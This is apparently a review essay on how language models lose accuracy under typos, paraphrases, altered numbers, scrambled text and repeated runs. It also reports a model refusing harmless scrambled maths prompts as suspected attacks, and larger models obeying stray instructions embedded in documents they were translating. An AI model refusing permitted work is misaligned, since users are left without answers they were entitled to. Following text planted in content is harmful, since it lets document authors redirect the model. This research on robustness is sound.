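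The film-review results support this only in part. The models were 95 to 97 percent accurate, yet they changed their answer at least once on 6 to 19 percent of reviews. If errors had occurred independently in each setting, that figure would have been 46 to 67 percent. Chance may explain some of the changes, since the settings included different levels of randomness. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their robustness was 78 and 56 percent.

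### Model size and reasoning

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that scale will solve the problem. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table gives the average points each model lost under the most damaging alteration of each type. Word changes include typos and extra spaces, and padding means adding characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

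| Model | Word changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Each open model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Padding reduced accuracy less in larger open models, and very little in the two commercial models. Word changes still reduced every model's accuracy considerably. This is consistent with the image results, because on a probit line the gap shrinks slowly until accuracy is already high. On the illustrative line, raising original accuracy from 70 to 90 percent narrows the gap only from 27 points to 18. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

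Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from altering questions and how much from differences in question difficulty. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, alterations accounted for more than half. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in their sensitivity to how a question is presented. This fits the prediction that shift causes a larger share of failures as models improve. However, they ran each altered question only once, so the estimate also includes failures due to chance.

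Other studies show that the benefit of scale depends on how the input changes. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, had 13 models finish partly worked school mathematics problems, some with planted flaws. They defined robustness as accuracy with the flaw divided by accuracy without it. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 0.194 in this ratio when the flaw was an arithmetic error, but only 0.065 when it was a change of units. Irrelevant extra steps barely affected even small models, so there was little for scale to improve. These gains are rough estimates because the sizes of the commercial models are guesses.

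The arithmetic errors cut accuracy from 80 to 22 percent for the small Ministral 3B and from 99 to 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 lost far fewer points, but its error rate rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 percent. That ratio is imprecise because there were so few problems, but it shows that a small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) examines tokenization, the division of text into the pieces a model reads. Dividing text in unusual ways caused a relative performance loss on multilingual mathematics of 14.65 percent at 4 billion parameters and 10.84 percent at 14 billion, with most of the improvement achieved by 8 billion. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a theoretical paper, also predicts diminishing returns. In its simplified model, the largest shift a network can tolerate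 grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating twice the shift requires four times the capacity.

Larger models sometimes do worse. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, gave models tasks such as translating a document that contained stray remarks like "revise this paragraph". A model passed only if it did the task and ignored all the remarks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 38 percent at 235 billion. Su and colleagues think larger models read too much into the text and mistake the remarks for instructions. Further training aimed at this failure recovered part of the loss, which suggests that the failure depends on what developers train for and isn't inevitable in larger models.

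Larger vision-language models can also be less stable than smaller ones. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), adding text to pictures changed 25 percent of the answers from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and 39 percent from an 8-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's original accuracy was only about 44 percent, so this is weak evidence about models that have mastered a task.

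Reasoning before answering has no consistent effect on robustness either. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from word changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Su and colleagues found that it made the Qwen3 models that use their whole network for every word, which have up to about 32 billion parameters, more likely to follow stray remarks. It helped the models that use only part of their network at a time, including the largest Qwen3 model.

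### When the training data include almost everything

The image studies relied on distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar data, which is harder when models are pretrained on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web images already contain blur and compression artifacts, so most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on those images. High ImageNet-C scores may therefore reflect exposure to similar corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar data.

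*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by filtering a web-scale collection until it contained only natural photographs, training models on it, and testing them on drawings and other renditions. The models showed the same weaknesses as earlier ones, and the paper calls the apparent progress an illusion. Li and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. On six distortions they invented, which should be rare even on the web, the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

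If the training data cover what a company's users send, it matters little to the company whether a model succeeds because it saw similar inputs in training or because it generalizes. It does matter for inputs that the web could not have supplied, such as a firm's private forms or questions about a product launched last week. Training on broad data therefore makes many old shifts harmless, but we can't infer from this how a model will handle those inputs.

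Language models learn in several phases, so *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines "out of distribution" relative to a particular phase. It counts an input as unfamiliar if the input is unlikely in at least one phase that matters for the task. For example, a regional expression might appear often in web text but never in the conversations that developers later use to train the model as an assistant.

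### Error rates below 1 percent

The case for robustness as the binding constraint mostly concerns models that rarely fail, for which there is the least evidence. The highest accuracy in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' experiments was 97 percent, and they used only 100 items per dataset or type of flaw, as did Aravindan and Kejriwal. Suppose a model's true error rates were 0.1 percent on original inputs and 0.84 percent on shifted ones, as in the last row of the illustrative table. A test of 100 items would show no errors about 90 percent of the time on original inputs and about 43 percent of the time on shifted ones, so the two error rates could easily look identical despite an eightfold difference.

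Larger tests would also need a smaller share of flawed questions. When Romanou and colleagues had a sample of their altered questions checked, 99.8 percent kept all the crucial information. That is enough to measure a drop in accuracy of several percentage points. But if the other 0.2 percent became unanswerable, they alone would cause twice as many errors as a model with 99.9 percent accuracy makes on the original questions.

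It is therefore unknown whether a line relating shifted accuracy to original accuracy that fits at 90 percent still holds at 99.99 percent. If the illustrative line held there, models would fail about 13 times as often on shifted inputs as on original ones. If shifted accuracy instead stopped improving at 99 percent, they would fail 100 times as often.

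## How much do models lose when a familiar problem is altered?

Much of the evidence that language models are fragile comes from testing them on altered versions of benchmark problems they usually solve. The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on how the problems were changed and whether the researchers' answers to the new versions are correct.

### How researchers alter a problem

Take an invented problem: "Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils. How many pencils does she buy?" The answer is 36.

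| Alteration | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Maya becomes Omar | Still 36 |
| New number | 3 boxes become 5 | Now 60 |
| Irrelevant clause | "Four of the pencils are shorter than the rest" | Still 36 |
| Paraphrase | "Maya gets 3 boxes, each with 12 pencils. What is the total?" | Still 36 |
| Typing error | "Maya buys 3 boxse of 12 pencils" | Still 36 |
| New layout | The question comes before the facts | Still 36 |

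When the numbers change, researchers have to work out the new answer, and any slip they make counts as a mistake by the model.

The right answer also changes when researchers remove the constraint that makes a well-known puzzle work. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. If the doors are made of glass, the contestant can see the prize and should choose that door. A model that repeats the usual advice to switch gets this version wrong. Because the odd detail decides the answer here but is a distraction in the pencil problem, a model that learned to ignore odd details would do better on the pencil problem and worse on this one.

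### The 2024 starting point

In *GSM-Symbolic*, a commonly cited study, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models that developers have since replaced. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. They reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. In a separate test, they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows three of their 25 models.

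| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Stronger models lose little accuracy when a problem's names and numbers change, and even the larger losses are uncertain. A model with a true accuracy of 87 percent could easily score from 80 to 94 percent on 100 questions. Responding to criticism in the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that these drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Most models scored higher on the original problems than on a typical altered set, but all were tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier, every model would show a drop.

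The losses from irrelevant clauses are too large for that objection to explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Other clauses were less clearly irrelevant. One problem is to find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but a careful reader might wonder why it is a condition.

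*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a better-controlled version of this test, which pairs each misleading clause with a filler clause that contains the same number but suggests no calculation. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions must come from how the model interprets the clause. In a related check, padding problems with harmless text lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so extra length explains little of the loss.

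### Changed numbers in newer models

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) automates the number changes with software that extracts the calculation behind a problem, chooses new small numbers, rewrites the text and recomputes the answer. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by between 12 and 26 points for three open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b). On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, it mostly stayed near or above 98 percent.

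The GSM8K losses are surprisingly large, given that GPT-4o, an older model, lost only 0.1 points on *GSM-Symbolic*. The study's design may have inflated them. Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had first answered correctly, so random variation in its answers could only lower its score. A language model also planned the edits to the text, and some faulty problems may have passed the automatic checks and final audit.

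*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with code. Models predicted the output of 684 short programs, each with its original input and ten altered ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were both right 99 percent of the time on the original inputs. On the altered ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 19.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. Another test used altered inputs that made the programs crash. GPT-5.2 predicted an error only 15 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 73 percent for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller OpenAI model. Accuracy on the original inputs was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on the altered ones, even among leading models.

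The largest swings come from a much easier problem. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Over 60 attempts at each version, chance might explain a gap of up to about 20 percentage points, but not one of nearly 100.

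The same team asked control questions, such as how many siblings Alice has in total. Most models answered these almost perfectly, which rules out trouble with reading or adding the numbers. Every version of the puzzle assumes that all the children share the same parents, so this ambiguity can't explain the swings. But the versions also differ in whether brothers or sisters come first, so the numbers may not be the only cause.

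*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) still found strong fluctuations in the performance of DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. These reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did clearly better than ordinary models. Both had come out by January 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current models. Results from a few simple puzzles also can't show how common such fluctuations are.

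### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder problems. It applied 13 text changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The changes include inserting double negatives, replacing words according to a key, reversing the text, interleaving two problems and arranging the letters in a zigzag. The prompt explains how to decode the text where necessary, and a program can undo every change exactly, so the right answer stays the same.

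GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Open-weight models lost up to 54 percent. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts, which Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified as attacks. A user would still have received no answer, but the refusals are not evidence of weak reasoning.

The open-weight models' losses also have more than one possible cause. The models had to decode the text as well as solve the problem, and the researchers marked any response that reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) as wrong. To remove the decoding step, the researchers had models solve several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model still became less accurate.

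Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, a resilient model, scored only 65 percent on the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down a grid, compared with 99 percent when it ran back and forth. All the models did fairly well with word substitutions, which are closer to ordinary language.

These results are more encouraging than those for the Alice puzzle, but the two studies tested different generations of models. The resilient models are also commercial systems from 2026, while DeepSeek R1 is an open-weight model from early 2025. GPT-5.2's losses on altered program inputs suggest that not every recent commercial model is robust.

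### Paraphrases

People who use a model rarely phrase a request exactly as a benchmark does. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and several Qwen and Llama models, on 152 to 1,129 questions from each of four benchmarks. A language model paraphrased the questions, and automatic checks removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning. The researchers turned off random word choice so that differences in the answers would come from the wording of the questions.

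Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but results on individual questions changed much more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 73.7 percent, but for 21 percent of the questions, its grade depended on how the question was worded.

The GSM8K results suggest that some paraphrases were faulty. Every model, strong or weak, lost 3.3 to 6.4 points, which is what a few broken questions would cause. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0 to 89.7 percent, but recovered to 93.6 percent when the researchers counted its most common result for each question. People who checked about 1,250 paraphrases agreed with the automatic checks in 92 to 98 percent of cases, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions. Still, a 4-point loss is too close to the possible rate of faulty paraphrases to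 blame entirely on the model.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, the same group (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) then studied how success is spread across wordings. They define a question's accessibility, A, as the probability that a model answers it correctly when given one of its equivalent wordings at random. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of A over the questions. Two metrics summarize this profile, Access@k and Reliable@k, which are pass@k and pass^k with k different wordings instead of k runs of one prompt.

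In about half of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accessibility, the model with the higher Access@5 had the lower Reliable@5. On a test of calling software tools, GPT-5.4 Mini led the small Qwen3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 but trailed it by 6.8 points on Access@5. A company that can check answers and try again might prefer the Qwen model, while one that acts on every answer would want GPT-5.4 Mini.

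The median model's success depended on the wording for 55 percent of TruthfulQA questions and for 20 to 24 percent of questions in two mathematics benchmarks and the tool test. Faulty paraphrases could also account for some of this, since people disagreed with the automatic checks on 2 to 3 percent of the pairs they reviewed. If every disagreement were a faulty paraphrase, a question with seven paraphrases would have a 13 to 20 percent chance of including at least one. That could explain much of the instability in mathematics, but not the 55 percent on TruthfulQA.

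Chance doesn't explain the effect of rewording either. In a smaller experiment, four models answered each of seven wordings of every question five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, they differed 17.2 percent of the time across wordings and 6.6 percent of the time within the same wording.

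### Typing errors and prompt layout

Typing errors reduced the newest models' performance more than paraphrases did. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one word in ten in questions from four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics. They tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 questions per benchmark and commercial models on 100.

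| Model | Clean text | Wrong neighboring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 lost 9 points from wrong keys, similar to the loss Romanou and colleagues found in GPT-5 from the most damaging word changes. Reasoning made the loss larger. Filler such as "um" barely affected the small models, so longer text isn't the cause.

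Some of the loss may occur because typing errors make problems unsolvable. Zhu and colleagues found that failures on GSM8K mainly involved numbers, and if a typing error turns 48 into 84, nobody can recover the intended answer. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Swapping letters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by 28 points in the main experiment, but by only 1 point in a controlled experiment with the same share of mistyped words.

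Layout can matter even more for small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the sentence that the model had to classify by topic or sentiment. Five models' scores fell by between 6 and 47 points, but the change had little effect on two reasoning benchmarks. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

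### Do these losses show memorization?

Researchers often attribute such losses to contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and the model recalls answers to the originals but fails when details change. Mirzadeh et al. suggest contamination as one explanation for higher scores on the original problems. Nezhurina et al. show how leaked tests could give high benchmark scores to models that fail the Alice puzzle.

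A loss of accuracy alone doesn't show that models memorized the original problems. If they had, alterations should turn right answers into wrong ones much more often than the reverse. The paraphrase results don't always fit that pattern. Qwen3 1.7B was as accurate on the original TruthfulQA questions as it was by majority vote over all their wordings, but the two results differed on 23 percent of questions. Gains and losses canceled out, which points to general sensitivity to wording.

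In *GSM-Symbolic*, models lost more accuracy when a problem's numbers changed than when its names did. Memorization would explain this, because a recalled answer stays correct when a name changes but not when a number does. Harder arithmetic could also explain it, since the altered problems had slightly longer answers. But Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of the models they tested could add numbers of that length almost perfectly, which weakens the arithmetic explanation for those two.

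The table lists rival explanations and ways to test them.

| Rival explanation | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harder arithmetic | Ask control questions that need similar calculations | Nezhurina and colleagues |
| Ambiguous rewording | Use changes that a program can undo exactly | Golikov and colleagues |
| Refusals | Count them separately from wrong answers | Golikov and colleagues |
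| Faulty scoring | Score the same responses in another way | Karmakar and Chatterjee |
| Sampling noise | Run every version many times | Nezhurina and colleagues |

Faulty scoring can produce a large false drop in accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason step by step on science questions, measured accuracy fell from 71–90 percent to 10–20 percent. Their scoring program looked for the answer only at the start of the response or the start of its last line. Correcting the program removed most of the drop.

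Ruling out these rival explanations doesn't prove memorization. A more direct test compares a model's scores on a public benchmark and on new, unpublished problems of the same style and difficulty, such as GSM1K, which mirrors GSM8K. If the model does worse on the new problems, leaked answers are a likely cause. Its public score then overstated its ability from the start, and the company needs a model that makes fewer errors on ordinary problems, not just one that is less sensitive to changes.

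### What alterations cost in use

None of these studies measured how often such alterations occur in real requests. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases only approximate how users would phrase a question. Any estimate of how much accuracy models lose to these alterations in real use therefore rests partly on judgment.

New names, numbers and wording appear in almost every real request, so even a small loss from them would matter. The average loss seems small for most strong models, except for GPT-5.2 on altered program inputs. Irrelevant details are also normal in emails and documents, but the large losses that *GSM-Symbolic* reports from them are for 2024 models. Hardly anyone sends a model text arranged in a zigzag, so failures on it matter little in practice.

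One mistyped word in ten is a lot. If one message in twenty were that badly typed, GPT-5.4's 9-point loss on those messages would lower its overall accuracy by about half a point. That hardly matters for a task the model already fails 9 percent of the time. In a job that tolerates one failure in a thousand, the same loss would cause about five failures in a thousand, although a model accurate enough for that job might lose less accuracy on such messages.

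## Are the remaining failures caused by altered inputs or by chance?

A single failure on an altered problem may be due to chance, so researchers have to test the model on each version several times. If the model fails one version every time but always solves similar ones, something about that version causes the failure. If it fails every version every time, it probably can't solve that kind of problem.

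Two large studies from 2026 used repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues tested models on simple questions, and Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks that require software tools.

### Repeatable and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into a repeatable part (bias) and a part that varies between runs (variance). For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, one version of the split is:

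1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the probability that two runs both fail. The second term is the probability that the first run fails and the second run succeeds. The sum of the second term over all questions, divided by the total error, is the share of failures that one retry would fix if someone noticed them. When a model solves a question 90 percent of the time, a retry fixes 90 percent of its failures on that question. Neither retrying nor voting over repeated runs helps with a question the model never solves.

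Hägele and colleagues generally ran each question at least 30 times on models from 2025. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors, and their errors on easy questions became more repeatable. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The random share was also higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These results don't isolate chance perfectly, because the multiple-choice prompts contained different worked examples on each run.

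A study that runs each original and altered question once can estimate the average loss of accuracy, but it can't show whether a particular answer changed because of the alteration or by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and measured how much of the uncertainty in the difference between their scores came from the choice of questions and how much from variation between runs. Variation between runs was usually the larger source. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from variation between runs.

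### A test of simple questions

Kelly and colleagues based *Humanity's First Exam* on social media posts that showed AI models making elementary mistakes, and wrote new questions to test the same skills. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the picture, which can also change the right answer. The researchers ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without search or other tools.

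They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four runs, and applied a similar rule to the variants. They also dropped a family if fewer than three out of four people could answer its original question. People answered the remaining originals correctly 91 percent of the time.

The results therefore overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, since a random sample of simple requests would contain far fewer that cause them trouble. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the initial filter did not target their particular mistakes. But newer models may share weaknesses with the earlier ones, and the researchers also used the tested models' answers to help decide which prompts to remove in the final checks.

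The table shows the top five models and two others. The last column gives the probability of 16 successes if all runs were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One run | At least one of four | All four | All 16 across a family | All 16 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
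| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single run. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when every run had to succeed across a family of four prompts, each run four times. Much of this fall comes from small chances of failure compounding over 16 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one run and by 29.4 points when all 16 must succeed, but only the smaller gap affects someone who asks a single question.

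If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 percent chance of success on every run, it would succeed on all 16 runs in a family 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score is 92.4 percent, which means that its failures are concentrated on a few prompts in a few families.

The model failed 73 of its 3,264 runs. The only combination that fits all its scores is 11 prompts failed on all six runs, one failed on five runs and two failed once each, so a retry would have fixed only about 4 percent of the failures. Some of the 11 prompts may have faulty answer keys, which would also make the model appear to fail on every run. When Kelly and colleagues had another model check the wrong answers from all 18 models, it flagged about 3 percent as possibly correct.

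GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were much more random when it reasoned less. At its low reasoning setting, it solved 97.9 percent of prompts at least once in four runs, but only 90.7 percent on all four. Prompts it failed every time accounted for at most 40 percent of its failures at this setting, compared with 90 percent at the highest. Extra reasoning removed nearly all the random failures but barely changed how many prompts it could solve at all.

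Most models don't show such a clear pattern. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-run score came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts that it failed on only some. A single failure in six runs lowers a prompt's score for four successes from 1 to 1/3, so occasional failures count heavily in the shortfall. Prompts that models failed every time therefore probably caused more than half of the individual wrong answers.

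Six runs are also too few to show that a model will always fail a prompt. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a prompt on each run would fail all six runs about 53 percent of the time.

### Failures on one prompt in a family

A model that lacks a skill should fail most of the prompts in a family that tests it. This rarely happened among the top 12 models. In 61 to 85 percent of the families where one of these models had any failure, it failed only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on every run.

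Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent on the 16-run measure. It would have scored 77.4 percent if failures on the four prompts had been independent. Across the top 12 models, this difference ranged from 1.9 to 7.8 points. Failing one prompt therefore only weakly predicted failing the other three.

However, different models tended to fail the same prompt, so the failures were not scattered at random. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant caused 78 failed runs, while the other three prompts together caused 11. Kim and colleagues found a similar concentration in mathematics problems built from templates, where particular names and numbers caused a disproportionate share of the failures.

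Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because almost every model solved almost every family at least once. That is a weak test, because a model needs only one correct run out of 16 to pass, even if it can solve only one of the four prompts. Failing the same prompt six times may mean that the model can't handle some detail, such as one object partly hiding another.

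These results offer little evidence that changing a question made it harder. Among the top 12 models, the share of prompts on which all four runs succeeded differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants. The original was the most-failed prompt in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance with four prompts. Earlier studies altered public benchmark problems that models might have memorized, whereas here both the originals and the variants were new.

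About 8 percent of the wrong answers fit the idea that models rely on familiar versions of problems. In these, the model answered a well-known riddle as if its key condition had not changed, or accepted a false premise.

The rest could still be failures under distribution shift in a particular product. If customers often sent photographs of overlapping objects and the developers had tested only clear ones, accuracy would be lower in use than in testing. The exam can't show how often this happens, because it includes no data on what customers send.

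### Why pictures cause most of the wrong answers

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Of 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element.

These figures are approximate. A language model, Claude Fable 5.2, read one failed response for each combination of prompt and model and assigned a cause. A second model assigned the same cause 84 percent of the time. Pictures appear in 58 percent of the prompts, so a test with fewer pictures would have a smaller share of visual errors.

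Pictures were still harder after allowing for their number. The top nine models scored 83 to 97 percent on the 16-run measure for text-only families and 64 to 89 percent for families with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high improved its score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision. Extra reasoning helps more with mistakes in a procedure than with misread pictures.

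People had trouble with different types of questions than the models did. Before the researchers removed the hardest original questions, people scored highest on vision, at 84 percent, and lowest on mathematics and rule-following, at 76 percent. On the final set of original questions, the models scored 83 percent on vision and 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following. A company therefore can't assume that a visual task is safe to automate just because its staff find it easy.

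The weakness also varies between models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 90 percent on vision, slightly above its score on reasoning and language. The weakness matters only for some uses, such as reading photographed receipts, and would not affect an assistant that handles text messages.

### Agents with faults, new formats and paraphrases

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The researchers left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

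They ran each task five times and measured three kinds of consistency:

- **Outcome consistency** is the (2p − 1)² score described earlier, averaged over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two.
- **Trajectory consistency** compares the agent's actions across runs, including which kinds it takes and in what order.
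- **Resource consistency** falls as the time, cost and number of calls vary. It is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over these resources.

They tested three kinds of alteration and measured robustness as accuracy with the alteration divided by accuracy without it. GPT-4o paraphrased each task five times, using the abbreviations, fragments and small typos of casual messages. Software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 percent of calls. Other software changed formats, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or turning "14:00" into "2:00 PM".

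Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores, which combine the two benchmarks. The averages below are across the 15 agents.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Faults and changed formats made little difference to most agents. The agents differed much more in how well they handled paraphrases and how consistent they were across repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since agents that could handle technical failures still had trouble with casual wording.

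The fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. If 20 percent of calls start out faulty, only 2.1 percent of all calls would return a fault to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The format changes were also modest, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they left out disruptions such as redesigned databases and new software versions.

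The consistency and robustness scores also cannot be compared directly, because they use different scales. An outcome consistency of 0.84 could mean that one run in five had a different outcome on a quarter of the tasks, which could change average accuracy by as little as 5 points. A robustness of 0.84 means the agent lost 16 percent of its normal accuracy.

### How many failures come from each cause?

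We can convert outcome consistency to a common scale, failures per 100 tasks, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). If the consistency score is C, the average of p(1 − p) is (1 − C)/4, which is the random part of the error in the earlier formula.

The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker solved 80 percent of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.85. That consistency implies a random error of 0.15/4, or 3.75 percentage points, which rises to about 4.7 after a standard correction for having only five runs. A retry would therefore fix about five of the agent's 20 failures per 100 tasks. For the six agents with the highest overall reliability, a retry would fix 19 to 31 percent of failures.

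The same agent had a robustness to paraphrases of 0.90, so its accuracy on paraphrased tasks would be about 72 percent. Its 28 failures per 100 paraphrased tasks divide roughly as follows:

| Source of failure | Failures per 100 paraphrased tasks |
|---|---|
| Repeatable failure, even with the original wording | 15 |
| Chance, even with the original wording | 5 |
| Added by the paraphrase | 8 |

The split is approximate because it combines averages from two quite different benchmarks. Repeated runs were also not perfectly identical, because the simulated customer in *τ-bench* can reword its messages and GAIA agents search a changing web. Some of the five failures attributed to chance may therefore come from changed inputs. On the other hand, Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice where they could, so agents with ordinary settings might be less consistent.

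This evidence supports the claim that agents are unreliable more strongly than the claim that distribution shift is the main cause. If this agent handled every paraphrase as well as the original wording, it would still fail 20 percent of tasks. Making it perfectly consistent between runs would not be enough either, because it could fail the same task every time. The largest group of failures is repeatable and occurs on ordinary versions of the tasks, which makes it a problem of average accuracy.

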